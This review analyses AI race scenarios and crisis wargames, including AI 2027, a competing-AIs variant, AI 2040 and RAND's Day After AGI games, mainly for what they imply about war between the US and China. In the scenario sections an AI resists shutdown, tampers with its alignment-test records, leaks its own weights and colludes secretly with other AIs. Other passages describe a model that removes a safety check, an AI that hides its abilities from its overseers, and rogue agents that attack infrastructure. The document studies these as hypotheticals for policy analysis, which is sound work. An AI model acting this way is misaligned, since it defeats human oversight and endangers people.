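Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this path. They think it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment and leaves a small committee with enormous power. A proposed alternative, *AI 2040*, followed in July 2026.

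### Why open war never comes

The AI Futures Project's *Summary* predicts that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal, and in the second China also surrenders without knowing it.

Consensus-1 is the story's solution to the commitment problem. Engineers who can build an AI that reliably pursues given goals could also build one that enforces a treaty. If one country decided to cheat after each had moved 30 percent of its AI infrastructure to the new system, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Breaking the treaty gets riskier as either side replaces more chips.

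This removes the reason for war only if the new AI does what the treaty requires and each side can check that the other is installing it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say nobody can build such a system today. In their scenario it appears in 2028 or 2029, after the most dangerous period.

It is much less clear why China does not attack during that period. In the race ending, a desperate General Secretary expects that the United States could topple him, and Washington rejects his best offer. In the slowdown ending, China considers war in December 2027 and does not get the agreement it wants. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why the diplomats fail to reach a treaty but not why China decides not to fight. In the Centre for Future Generations' Hot War story, a Chinese president who has the same fear and receives a similar refusal from Washington lands troops on Taiwan within a month.

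DeepCent-2 may help explain why the two sides avoid war in the race ending. By early 2028 it is working with its American counterpart, and it gains nothing from a war that could destroy data centres on both sides. But this does not explain why they avoid war in the last weeks of 2027.

The authors' method may also have kept war out of the story. A writer who keeps asking what would happen next will usually pick the most likely next step, which in any single month is almost never war. If war had a 3 percent chance each month, peace would be the best guess every month, but war would be slightly more likely than not to occur within two years. Rewriting the story many times doesn't remove this effect if the authors ask the same question of each draft. The absence of war from both endings is therefore weak evidence that a race like this would stay peaceful.

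### The variant with competing AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes much closer to war. Its author, who signs as Steven, wrote it during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. It keeps the original's dates and makes two main changes. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Steven also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI better at manipulating people.

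Competition pushes the companies to release their models early. In mid-2027 a NeuroMorph model updating a hospital's medication software knowingly removes a safety check, and four patients die. Public anger leads to closer federal oversight before the worst dangers appear.

In September Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, expects the company to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. It then allies with DeepCent's AI. After the memo leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the Elaris model, to test each other's alignment. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the President shuts it down anyway. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to computers around the world.

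On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights online and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them resist. Washington threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4 and offers 15 percent of its AI compute to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. More than a dozen states, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4. Some let it choose targets for drones and cruise missiles.

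On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits a major Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The President is tempted to ignore the warnings, but Elara-3 advises him to make a deal because Agent-4 and its Chinese ally are behind many of the threats and do not fear retaliation as people do. The United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure. The three AI systems then agree on a treaty. They also secretly divide outer space, with only a quarter going to Elara-3 and the humans it serves. Governments initially enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute.

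| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Variant with competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's leading AI | Serves its own goals | Serves the Oversight Committee | Serves the US government |
| Closest approach to war | Robot arms race, 2028–2029 | Vague Chinese threats of war, early 2028 | Drone strike and nuclear threats, December 2027 |
| Who knows about the secret deal | Only the AI systems | The AI systems and the White House | The AI systems and a few senior American officials |
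| Fate of China's government | Dies with almost everyone else | Falls in a coup | Falls after the treaty |

Steven writes that the treaty could just as easily have collapsed into a world war. He chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, but both ran into problems. He does not know whether his ending resembles the original slowdown ending because he lacked imagination or because of something real about the situation. Kokotajlo found the upheaval a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic, and thought a third world war was possible. He still took the story seriously because similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises he helps run. He also conceded that the original slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

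The variant shows how much the ending depends on a few assumptions. Once Agent-4 fights back and other governments can run it, the original's long, quiet arms race becomes a shooting incident within weeks. The resemblance between the two scenarios does not show that such races tend to end in treaties, because the same people shaped both and the idea for the treaty came from the original.

### Objections to the plot

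Many other scenarios start their war in Taiwan. Chinese forces seized the island's chip factories in about a third of the recent *Intelligence Rising* games, but in *AI 2027* Taiwan is only discussed. This seems implausible at first, since American companies depend on Taiwan's TSMC for more than 80 percent of their AI chips.

The scenario's speed makes the omission easier to defend. AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence in four months, from August to December 2027. World production roughly doubles the stock of AI chips each year. If an invasion of Taiwan in August stopped all new supplies to the United States, the American stock in December would be about a fifth smaller than otherwise, and still several times China's. If AI progress were five times slower, the same research would take 20 months, and the invasion would leave the American stock more than two-thirds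 smaller. So within the range of speeds that Kokotajlo and colleagues consider plausible, a war over Taiwan could be almost useless to China or its best chance of catching up. This calculation covers only chips, and a Chinese leader might also attack out of desperation or to force Washington to negotiate.

AI 2027 portrays Beijing as less hostile than its theft of the model weights suggests. China asks for restraint in August, October and November 2027, and Washington rejects or ignores it each time. In the race ending, the General Secretary is more worried about misaligned AI than the President is. It is less convincing that Chinese leaders come to share the scenario's assumptions about AI so early. In mid-2026 they reorganise a whole industry around the race to AGI, whereas Mazarr has reported that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest. If Beijing doesn't believe that a lead of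 a few months could be decisive, it has less reason to steal the weights, centralise its research or threaten war. Critics have also charged that such scenarios encourage the race they describe.

Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, disputes the scenario's portrayal of both governments. The reviewer argues that great powers want to keep the strategic balance stable, and that any sign AI might undermine nuclear deterrence would terrify them. The reviewer finds it "extremely unrealistic" that the Oversight Committee would be jubilant about a chance to beat China, or that a president would gamble on making a deal before a war turned nuclear. The reviewer also notes that Bertrand Russell suggested after the Second World War that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war, or even start one, before the Soviets could build nuclear weapons.

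Washington did not follow Russell's advice, which supports the view that a leading power may hold back from using its advantage. But it kept building bombs, and the arms race went on for decades. Similarly, the President in *AI 2027* refuses to pause but never orders the strikes on Chinese data centres. His confidence that he could keep a war from going nuclear is harder to believe. The reviewer accepts that belief in a decisive advantage could by itself set off an arms race, so the dispute is mainly about how leaders would react to that belief. Neither side has direct evidence on this.

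A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's variant made nearly the opposite complaint, that it credits the public and the American government with too much competence. The reader cited polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue, and thought that four deaths in a hospital, or proof that a leading AI was misaligned, would make headlines for only a day.

The slowdown ending is open to a similar objection. The President merges six rival companies within weeks, and their chief executives agree in return for a share of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the merger would be a political and legal nightmare if the executives resisted. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* did not let American governments nationalise companies so easily. If OpenBrain could not obtain its rivals' compute, it would lose the fivefold advantage that lets it recover from the slowdown. China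 would then have less reason to fear falling hopelessly behind, and the United States could no longer expect to win the race after pausing to make its AI safe.

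## Exercises that simulate leaders facing advanced AI, 2025–2026

Much of the argument over *AI 2027* is about how a president or a general secretary would behave on learning that a rival was close to superintelligence. Since 2025, two organisations have run exercises in which people play such leaders. RAND holds short crisis meetings of a simulated US government, often with former officials taking part. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a much longer game in which other players represent China, the AI companies and the AI itself.

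### RAND's two-hour crisis meetings

RAND named its Day After AGI series after "The Day After", an older RAND method that it had used to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications industry used the method to work through an information-warfare crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect Washington to make most of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to address in advance. If they are right, officials can prepare by rehearsing such incidents.

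A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation from the players:

1. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.
2. An expert briefs them on an invented crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing mentions a change, politics and technology are as they are today. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action and agree on advice for the president.
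3. In the second turn the expert returns, usually with worse news. The group advises the president again and looks back at its earlier advice.
4. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several sessions. They look for the judgments on which the players' choices depended, and for the tools and "playbooks" (ready-made plans) that the players wished they had.

By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, with 13 to 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* has since put the number of sessions in the "hundreds". The published reports don't allow an exact count because they overlap. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each cover 26 games, but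 both include a scenario about business and civil society, so they may count some games twice.

Most published crisis scenarios about China give the players roles in Washington, but RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games with European players or settings. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

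The two-hour format leaves out the opponent. In the Washington crises nobody plays Beijing, and RAND writes the second turn in advance, so a group that recommends sabotage never faces retaliation. The sessions can show what experienced people are inclined to recommend and what information they ask for first, but not where their advice would lead. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game about relations between states, in which national leaders bring AGI into their societies amid economic and military pressures.

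### Two Moonshots and the belief in a lasting lead

Two Moonshots is the published RAND scenario most directly about the AI race. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

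*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of this crisis. Players had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's claim without an independent way to check either. The company also had a motive to exaggerate because it was asking for help. Participants in the Ottawa workshop had worried that such a false boast could provoke a rival.

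The players' advice depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who did wanted aggressive steps, even ones that could destabilise relations with China, and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures to take them quickly. How much time they thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who thinks of AGI as a very good office worker would expect to have years to respond, while someone who expects it to start an intelligence explosion may think there are only weeks.

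Players also disagreed about whether falling behind China was a worse danger than threats to humanity. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, and often proposed more investment, looser energy regulation, or giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

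This is useful evidence about how the belief in a decisive strategic advantage affects advice, but RAND drew it from notes of discussions and does not report in its summary how many players took each side. The belief also may not cause the advice, because an official who already favours confronting China may find it easier to believe that the winner of the race wins for good. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that rivals usually catch up within six months and the other half that they never do, with the rest of the briefing unchanged.

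Players in the economic games saw a tradeoff that the strategic argument tends to omit. Adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home as workers lost their jobs, while adopting it slowly could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position. According to RAND, they found no easy answer. One response is to prefer measures that make sense whether or not the first mover's advantage lasts. Frelinger and Mueller propose roughly this when they advise Washington to keep its long-term options open.

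### Cyber Surprise and the closing window

In Cyber Surprise, China already has an AI lead, though a narrower one. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter post about RAND's report, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI that can write software, analyse it and repair its weaknesses. The United States has long had secret access to Chinese networks, but begins to lose it as China patches its systems at unprecedented speed.

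Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to hit back hard. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO, or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished. Some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model, the reverse of the theft in *AI 2027*. Several called the choice "use-it-or-lose-it", because they feared a lasting change in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify the risk of retaliation.

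China's first move in this story is to repair its own software. The move is defensive, but it alarms Washington because the hidden access used for spying can also be used for sabotage, so closing it protects China from both. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to disable each other's AI projects. An AI that is good at fixing software could remove much of the cyber threat long before anyone builds superintelligence. A state that relied on that threat would have to act early, against a model that may not be dangerous enough to justify an attack.

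The players would have been less desperate if they had had reliable information about how close American models were to matching LING MAO. If an American company could produce something similar in three months, the United States could soon repair its own networks and look for new ways into China's. Washington could learn how close the companies were by asking them and testing their models, without spying on anyone.

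### Robot Insurgency and the wrong culprit

The Robot Insurgency scenario is about what a government should do when it does not know whether a state attacked it. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world. A week later, intelligence agencies confirm that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

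Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times in 2025, with 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely. Government people filled every seat in one session, but nine of the 12 players in another were junior analysts. In all four, the advice depended on who the players thought was responsible:

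| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks everywhere to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, because Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its deep cooperation. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, which made it harder to wait for better evidence.

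How sure officials need to be that China is responsible before they mobilise depends on which mistake they think is worse. Suppose that mobilising against an innocent China does three times as much harm as cooperating with a guilty one. Mobilising is then better only if China is more than 75 percent likely to be responsible. If cooperating with a guilty China is instead three times worse, perhaps because it gives Beijing time to invade Taiwan, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Two groups with the same intelligence could therefore recommend opposite responses. Officials would need China's help against two of the three suspected attackers, but a committee that expects trouble over Taiwan may still give priority to the possibility that China is responsible.

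Better forensics would solve only part of this problem. Players wanted to trace an AI agent's origin or owner reliably and to know whether an attack was deliberate. Tracing the agents to a Chinese laboratory would not show whether Beijing had launched them, the laboratory had lost control of them, or someone had stolen the model weights and used them elsewhere. The scenario makes the problem easier than in reality because the players learn the truth after a week. RAND suggests letting some future groups identify the attacker quickly. Comparing them with groups that cannot would show how much quick attribution changes the advice.

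The players found some measures that would help no matter who was responsible, including stronger defences for power, water and military communications, isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted ways to deter states that might exploit the chaos. Once they knew about the rogue AI, every group wanted to attack it, with options ranging from cutting off a single data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Every group also wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing before any crisis, to coordinate against a rogue AI. One group pointed out that such an AI might already control much of the world's telecommunications, so the channel would need to run on equipment the AI could not reach.

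Physical sabotage may be just as hard to attribute. In the Societal Warfare scenario, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and worries about its safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond. They thought the propaganda worked because its targets already distrusted the government and the AI companies, so exposing its origin might not make it less persuasive. State and local officials might encounter the campaign first and lack clear communication with federal agencies. A government that expected sabotage of its AI projects, as supporters of MAIM do, might mistake a foreign operation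 for a domestic movement, or treat real protesters as foreign agents.

### The AI Futures Project's game

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI, whereas RAND's players encounter it only through a briefing. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is Steven Adler's account of playing that role. The other players represent parties with influence over AI, such as governments and companies, and pursue those parties' goals. Each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months, during which the AI improves at the pace described in *AI 2027*. The organisers hope the players will steer the game to a peaceful ending.

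The person playing the AI first rolls dice to determine the AI's goals, which may match human values, conflict with them or do some of both. The other players have to infer these goals from the AI's behaviour. In *Intelligence Rising*, dice determine whether a finished system is safe, and no one plays the system. In CSIS's Red Kraken exercise, an AI played a human government.

Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence, because the AI soon becomes smarter than the person playing it. A human player may therefore make the AI too easy to outwit. The rules can also make it too hard to outwit, because the person running the game must decide how well an AI could persuade a president or hide its intentions. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had also played the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours,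 and wished for more faith in its accuracy. The participant felt that responses to creative strategies depended on what the game master had time to decide on the spot.

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published a tally of how its games ended. The available accounts are anecdotal, and some show how much depends on the person playing the AI. In one exercise of this kind, the AI systems all had goals that conflicted with human ones, yet they refused to improve themselves explosively because they doubted they could control their successors. In another, the Western AI was secretly on the humans' side but kept hiding its abilities, and the other Western players assumed the worst. The person playing the AI explained after the game that it had been trying to make the transition smooth.

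Other groups have borrowed the format. The *AGI × Animals Wargame* adapts it for the animal welfare movement, with four rounds in three hours and roles for farming companies and campaigners. Its organisers ran the original once before rewriting it.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

One player has described two AI Futures games with opposite endings. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was competent and worried, and found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

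The player thinks the difference came from bargaining power. Without an agreement, the United States would probably win the race and accept some risk that AI takes over. China would probably lose, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes a pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and unafraid. In the second game, China could not even win over trading partners such as Brazil, which feared opposing Washington. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later scenario of a US–China agreement, deals with a related problem.

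Two games are weak evidence, because the players may have differed and so may the AI's goals, which are set by dice roll in each game. The bargaining argument can be judged separately and seems sound as far as it goes, since a side that expects to do well without a deal can demand more. But China's weakness also depended on the starting point, about nine months before superintelligence, which left it little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pressed for a deal earlier.

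The AI in the second game sought power but observed some ethical limits. The companies missed its power-seeking because their safety tests mostly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which it avoided. Once the AI was persuasive enough, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used every human quarrel to advance their own goals. The player suspects that real systems may be less persuasive, in which case the game's rules partly caused the humans' defeat.

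The players also simplified the game by modelling AI systems as a few large groups, with the top five controlling about 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. A reader of the account objected that copies of the same model pursue different goals when their users give them different instructions, so there could be millions of separate AIs. A participant replied that copies in one company's data centres would mostly share the same instructions and work together. The number of separate AIs matters for war because secret deals of the kind that end *AI 2027* would be much harder for millions of AIs to reach or keep secret than for a handful.

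During the China-led game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories much more important. If the world had 100 units of compute and the factories added eight a month, destroying three quarters of the total would raise one month's output from 8 percent of the world's compute to almost a third. On a timeline as fast as that of *AI 2027*, an invasion of Taiwan could come too late to affect the AI race, but after strikes on data centres, the island's factories could decide the race within months. A government that bombs its rival's data centres to avoid a wider war might therefore give both sides a new reason to fight over Taiwan.

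## AI 2040, a scenario of a US–China agreement, July 2026

In one AI Futures game, an American government that wanted to pause AI got an agreement, but in another, a Chinese government that wanted the same thing did not. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* follows the more hopeful case from 2027 to 2040. The United States proposes a verified slowdown, China accepts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

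The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. The scenario centres on a US–China agreement called Plan A, which the project describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, started the project and had the final say on the text. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt wrote it with him. They think most AI policy proposals look worse once someone tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed, so they wrote such a story for their own proposal.

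Scott Alexander, who wrote a few passages of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its main rule is that American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the United States when doing so benefits them. The scenario can therefore explore whether a deal would survive Chinese cheating, but not whether Washington would sign or honor one.

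### How the two governments reach a deal

Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) describes the scenario year by year. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget.

The governments begin talks without a war or blockade forcing them to. According to Alexander, a series of alarming AI advances persuades the US government that it has lost control of events, but analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

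China's leaders accept because they worry about unemployment, unrest and AI that escapes control, and about what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. They are also behind, so they prefer an enforced tie to the result they expect. In *AI 2027* and the Hot War story, similar fears led Beijing to seek a pause, but Washington refused. The new step in *AI 2040* is that Washington changes its mind, which the scenario assumes under its rule about wise leaders.

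The agreement then develops in stages:

- In 2029 all new training stops, but companies may keep running the models they have. By the end of the year most of the world has joined the agreement, now called the Consortium.
- In 2030 research restarts under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever safety requires it, laboratories publish almost all their research, companies in many countries may catch up with the leaders, and the parties must be able to undo the growth in compute if the deal fails.
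- From 2030 to 2035 the governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until AI matches the top human experts in every field.
- In 2035 they hold capabilities at that level. Huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies watch them.
- In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and a careful move towards superintelligence begins.

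By then governments have started to hand critical institutions to AI systems they have learned to trust. Alexander describes a world in which presidents still run daily policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. In *AI 2027*, a similar transfer of weapons leads to nearly everyone dying. The outcomes differ because the alignment research of the 2030s succeeds in *AI 2040*.

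Rapid economic growth is another possible cause of war. In 2032 the economy grows by about 50 percent. Alexander calculates that if America later grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, an American economy that started out the same size as China's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The Consortium therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, adds that nations limit their growth to one doubling a year.

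### Counting the chips

The two governments do not trust each other, so the authors tried to design an agreement that would work even if each side cheated as much as it could. It controls hardware, because copying software takes seconds but training an advanced model takes huge numbers of chips that come from a handful of factories. Hamamoto describes the checks, which measure compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip:

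1. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases. Their suppliers declare sales.
2. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year they account for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s.
3. About 1 percent of sales still lead nowhere, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners retired the chips. Satellite images reveal half of the missing compute. Governments offer money and legal amnesty for information about the rest.
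4. Each side fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new models there.

Alexander estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, so estimates of the share that might stay hidden range from about 1 to 1.5 percent. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001 percent of the world's compute, even 1 percent is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s.

### Destroying compute instead of cities

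If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with far more chips than before. By 2034 the world in the scenario has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, more than 200 times the stock implied by the first declarations. To address this, AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's military. If the agreement fails, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys the chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. 80,000 Hours mentions a second method, kill switches that the rival controls.

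Under MAIM, a government that fears a rival's project has to attack data centres in the rival's homeland, which might provoke nuclear retaliation. Plan A moves the targets abroad and settles the rules in advance, so destroying them should not kill or surprise anyone. This is an improvement, provided that Canada and Mongolia agree to host the targets and the rivals stop once the chips are destroyed.

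The threat works less well against a project that nobody has found. Alexander reports AI 2040's estimate that a government using a hidden 1.5 percent of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. AI 2040 also considers a Chinese programme hidden under a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail. While the agreement holds, the secret project's 2.8 million H100s would fall from 1 percent of the world's compute at the start to about 0.005 percent by 2034.

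From 2035, however, the open projects stay at the level of top experts, while a hidden project could keep advancing. If it began in 2029 and needed slightly more than ten years, it would succeed around 2040, just as the Consortium lifts its limits, so the schedule leaves little margin. Mutual destruction would also remove the new compute that had made the hidden project insignificant, raising its share of what remained back to about 1 percent.

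### Four other plans and the authors' odds

The authors also sketch what might happen if the president chose differently in 2029.

In Plan B the United States tries to slow China by force. The president merges the work of the main American companies into one project under presidential control, announces a coalition, and says that those outside it "will become our adversaries". Other countries ask how they can check what the Americans are doing and get no good answer. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to AI or to escalate towards war. AI 2040 says that a well-run Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but it rates the risk of war as high. It also warns that a government might carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown that was supposed to justify it.

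In Plan C, the president talks to China for a year, and Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea press for a deal. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and Washington will not admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company pauses briefly, but its competitors catch up and the race resumes. For what happens next, *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the United States comes to dominate the world.

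Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Plan S is an indefinite halt to more capable AI, which one author has said might even be better than Plan A. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, gives the two reasons for preferring Plan A to Plan S. A permanent halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps in a worse political climate, and the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that a secret project would succeed.

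None of these sketches describes the war. In the discussion of the scenario, an author explained that the short versions end without a definite outcome. Plan B stops a little earlier than the Hot War story, while the president can still choose.

Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the six authors put on each plan happening.

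| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
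| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

AI 2040 thus gives the highest odds of happening to the plan it rates worst. Lifland estimates a 28 percent chance of an AI takeover even under Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, and Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under an earlier plan for a ten-year slowdown. The three figures do not measure quite the same thing, but a fourfold spread among people who worked on one document shows how uncertain such estimates are. In the interview, the odds of "Plan A (or something like it)" happening are also higher, at 5–20 percent, perhaps because the description is looser.

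The table gives no probability of war, though Kokotajlo lists a third world war among the five main problems the plan should solve. It therefore doesn't show how much Plan A would reduce the risk of war compared with a domestic slowdown.

### Whether governments would sign and stay

The most obvious objection is that AI 2040 assumes the political will its plan needs, as its authors largely admit. Alexander presents the document as something to have ready when a crisis makes politicians look for a plan, and asks critics what they would expect a government to do instead. That is a fair defence of writing the plan, but it does not raise the odds of 3 to 15 percent.

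Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scheme gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. He adds that each side must still trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and must believe that the other will not use inspections to spy. He notes that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready within one or two years. The first year's purchase records and site visits need few inventions, but the devices that detect secret training require new ones, so the deal would be most vulnerable to secret training soon after the signing.

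Enforcement is another problem. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no procedure for disputes short of destroying one another's data centres, and asks whether it is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines a small violation, in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and a pile of other complaints, and by the time it raises the matter, competitors have copied the technique and nobody thinks the issue is worth a diplomatic fight. This is a serious weakness, since a threat to destroy most of the world's compute is hard to believe over a single vague paper. The commenter expects regulation of this kind to slow progress by half at most.

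Kokotajlo expects the two governments to work such things out through daily contact. He compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project (quoted in Rodriguez and Cox 2026). Both governments in that alliance recognised a common enemy, and critics doubt that Washington and Beijing would see uncontrolled AI as one.

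He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Starting with domestic rules makes the first step easier, but if China declined the invitation, the result would be close to Plan C+, where Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 45 percent.

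### Cheap algorithms and the length of the pause

Limits on chips work only while dangerous AI needs many chips. Another reader of the announcement thinks that researchers who can publish freely will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wants governments to restrict such knowledge, as the United States has restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A requires nearly the opposite. One author replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew the efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, which would also destroy the deal.

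AI 2040 aims to slow the search for better algorithms and let AI improve mainly through more compute, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published idea. Dean has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing, since openness alone would not discourage researchers enough. A reader noted that relying on compute also carries a risk, because if a breakthrough came anyway in 2034, the world would have more than 200 times as many chips to run it on. Alexander accepts that no agreement will be verifiable once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, and he treats this as a reason to finish the job within a few decades.

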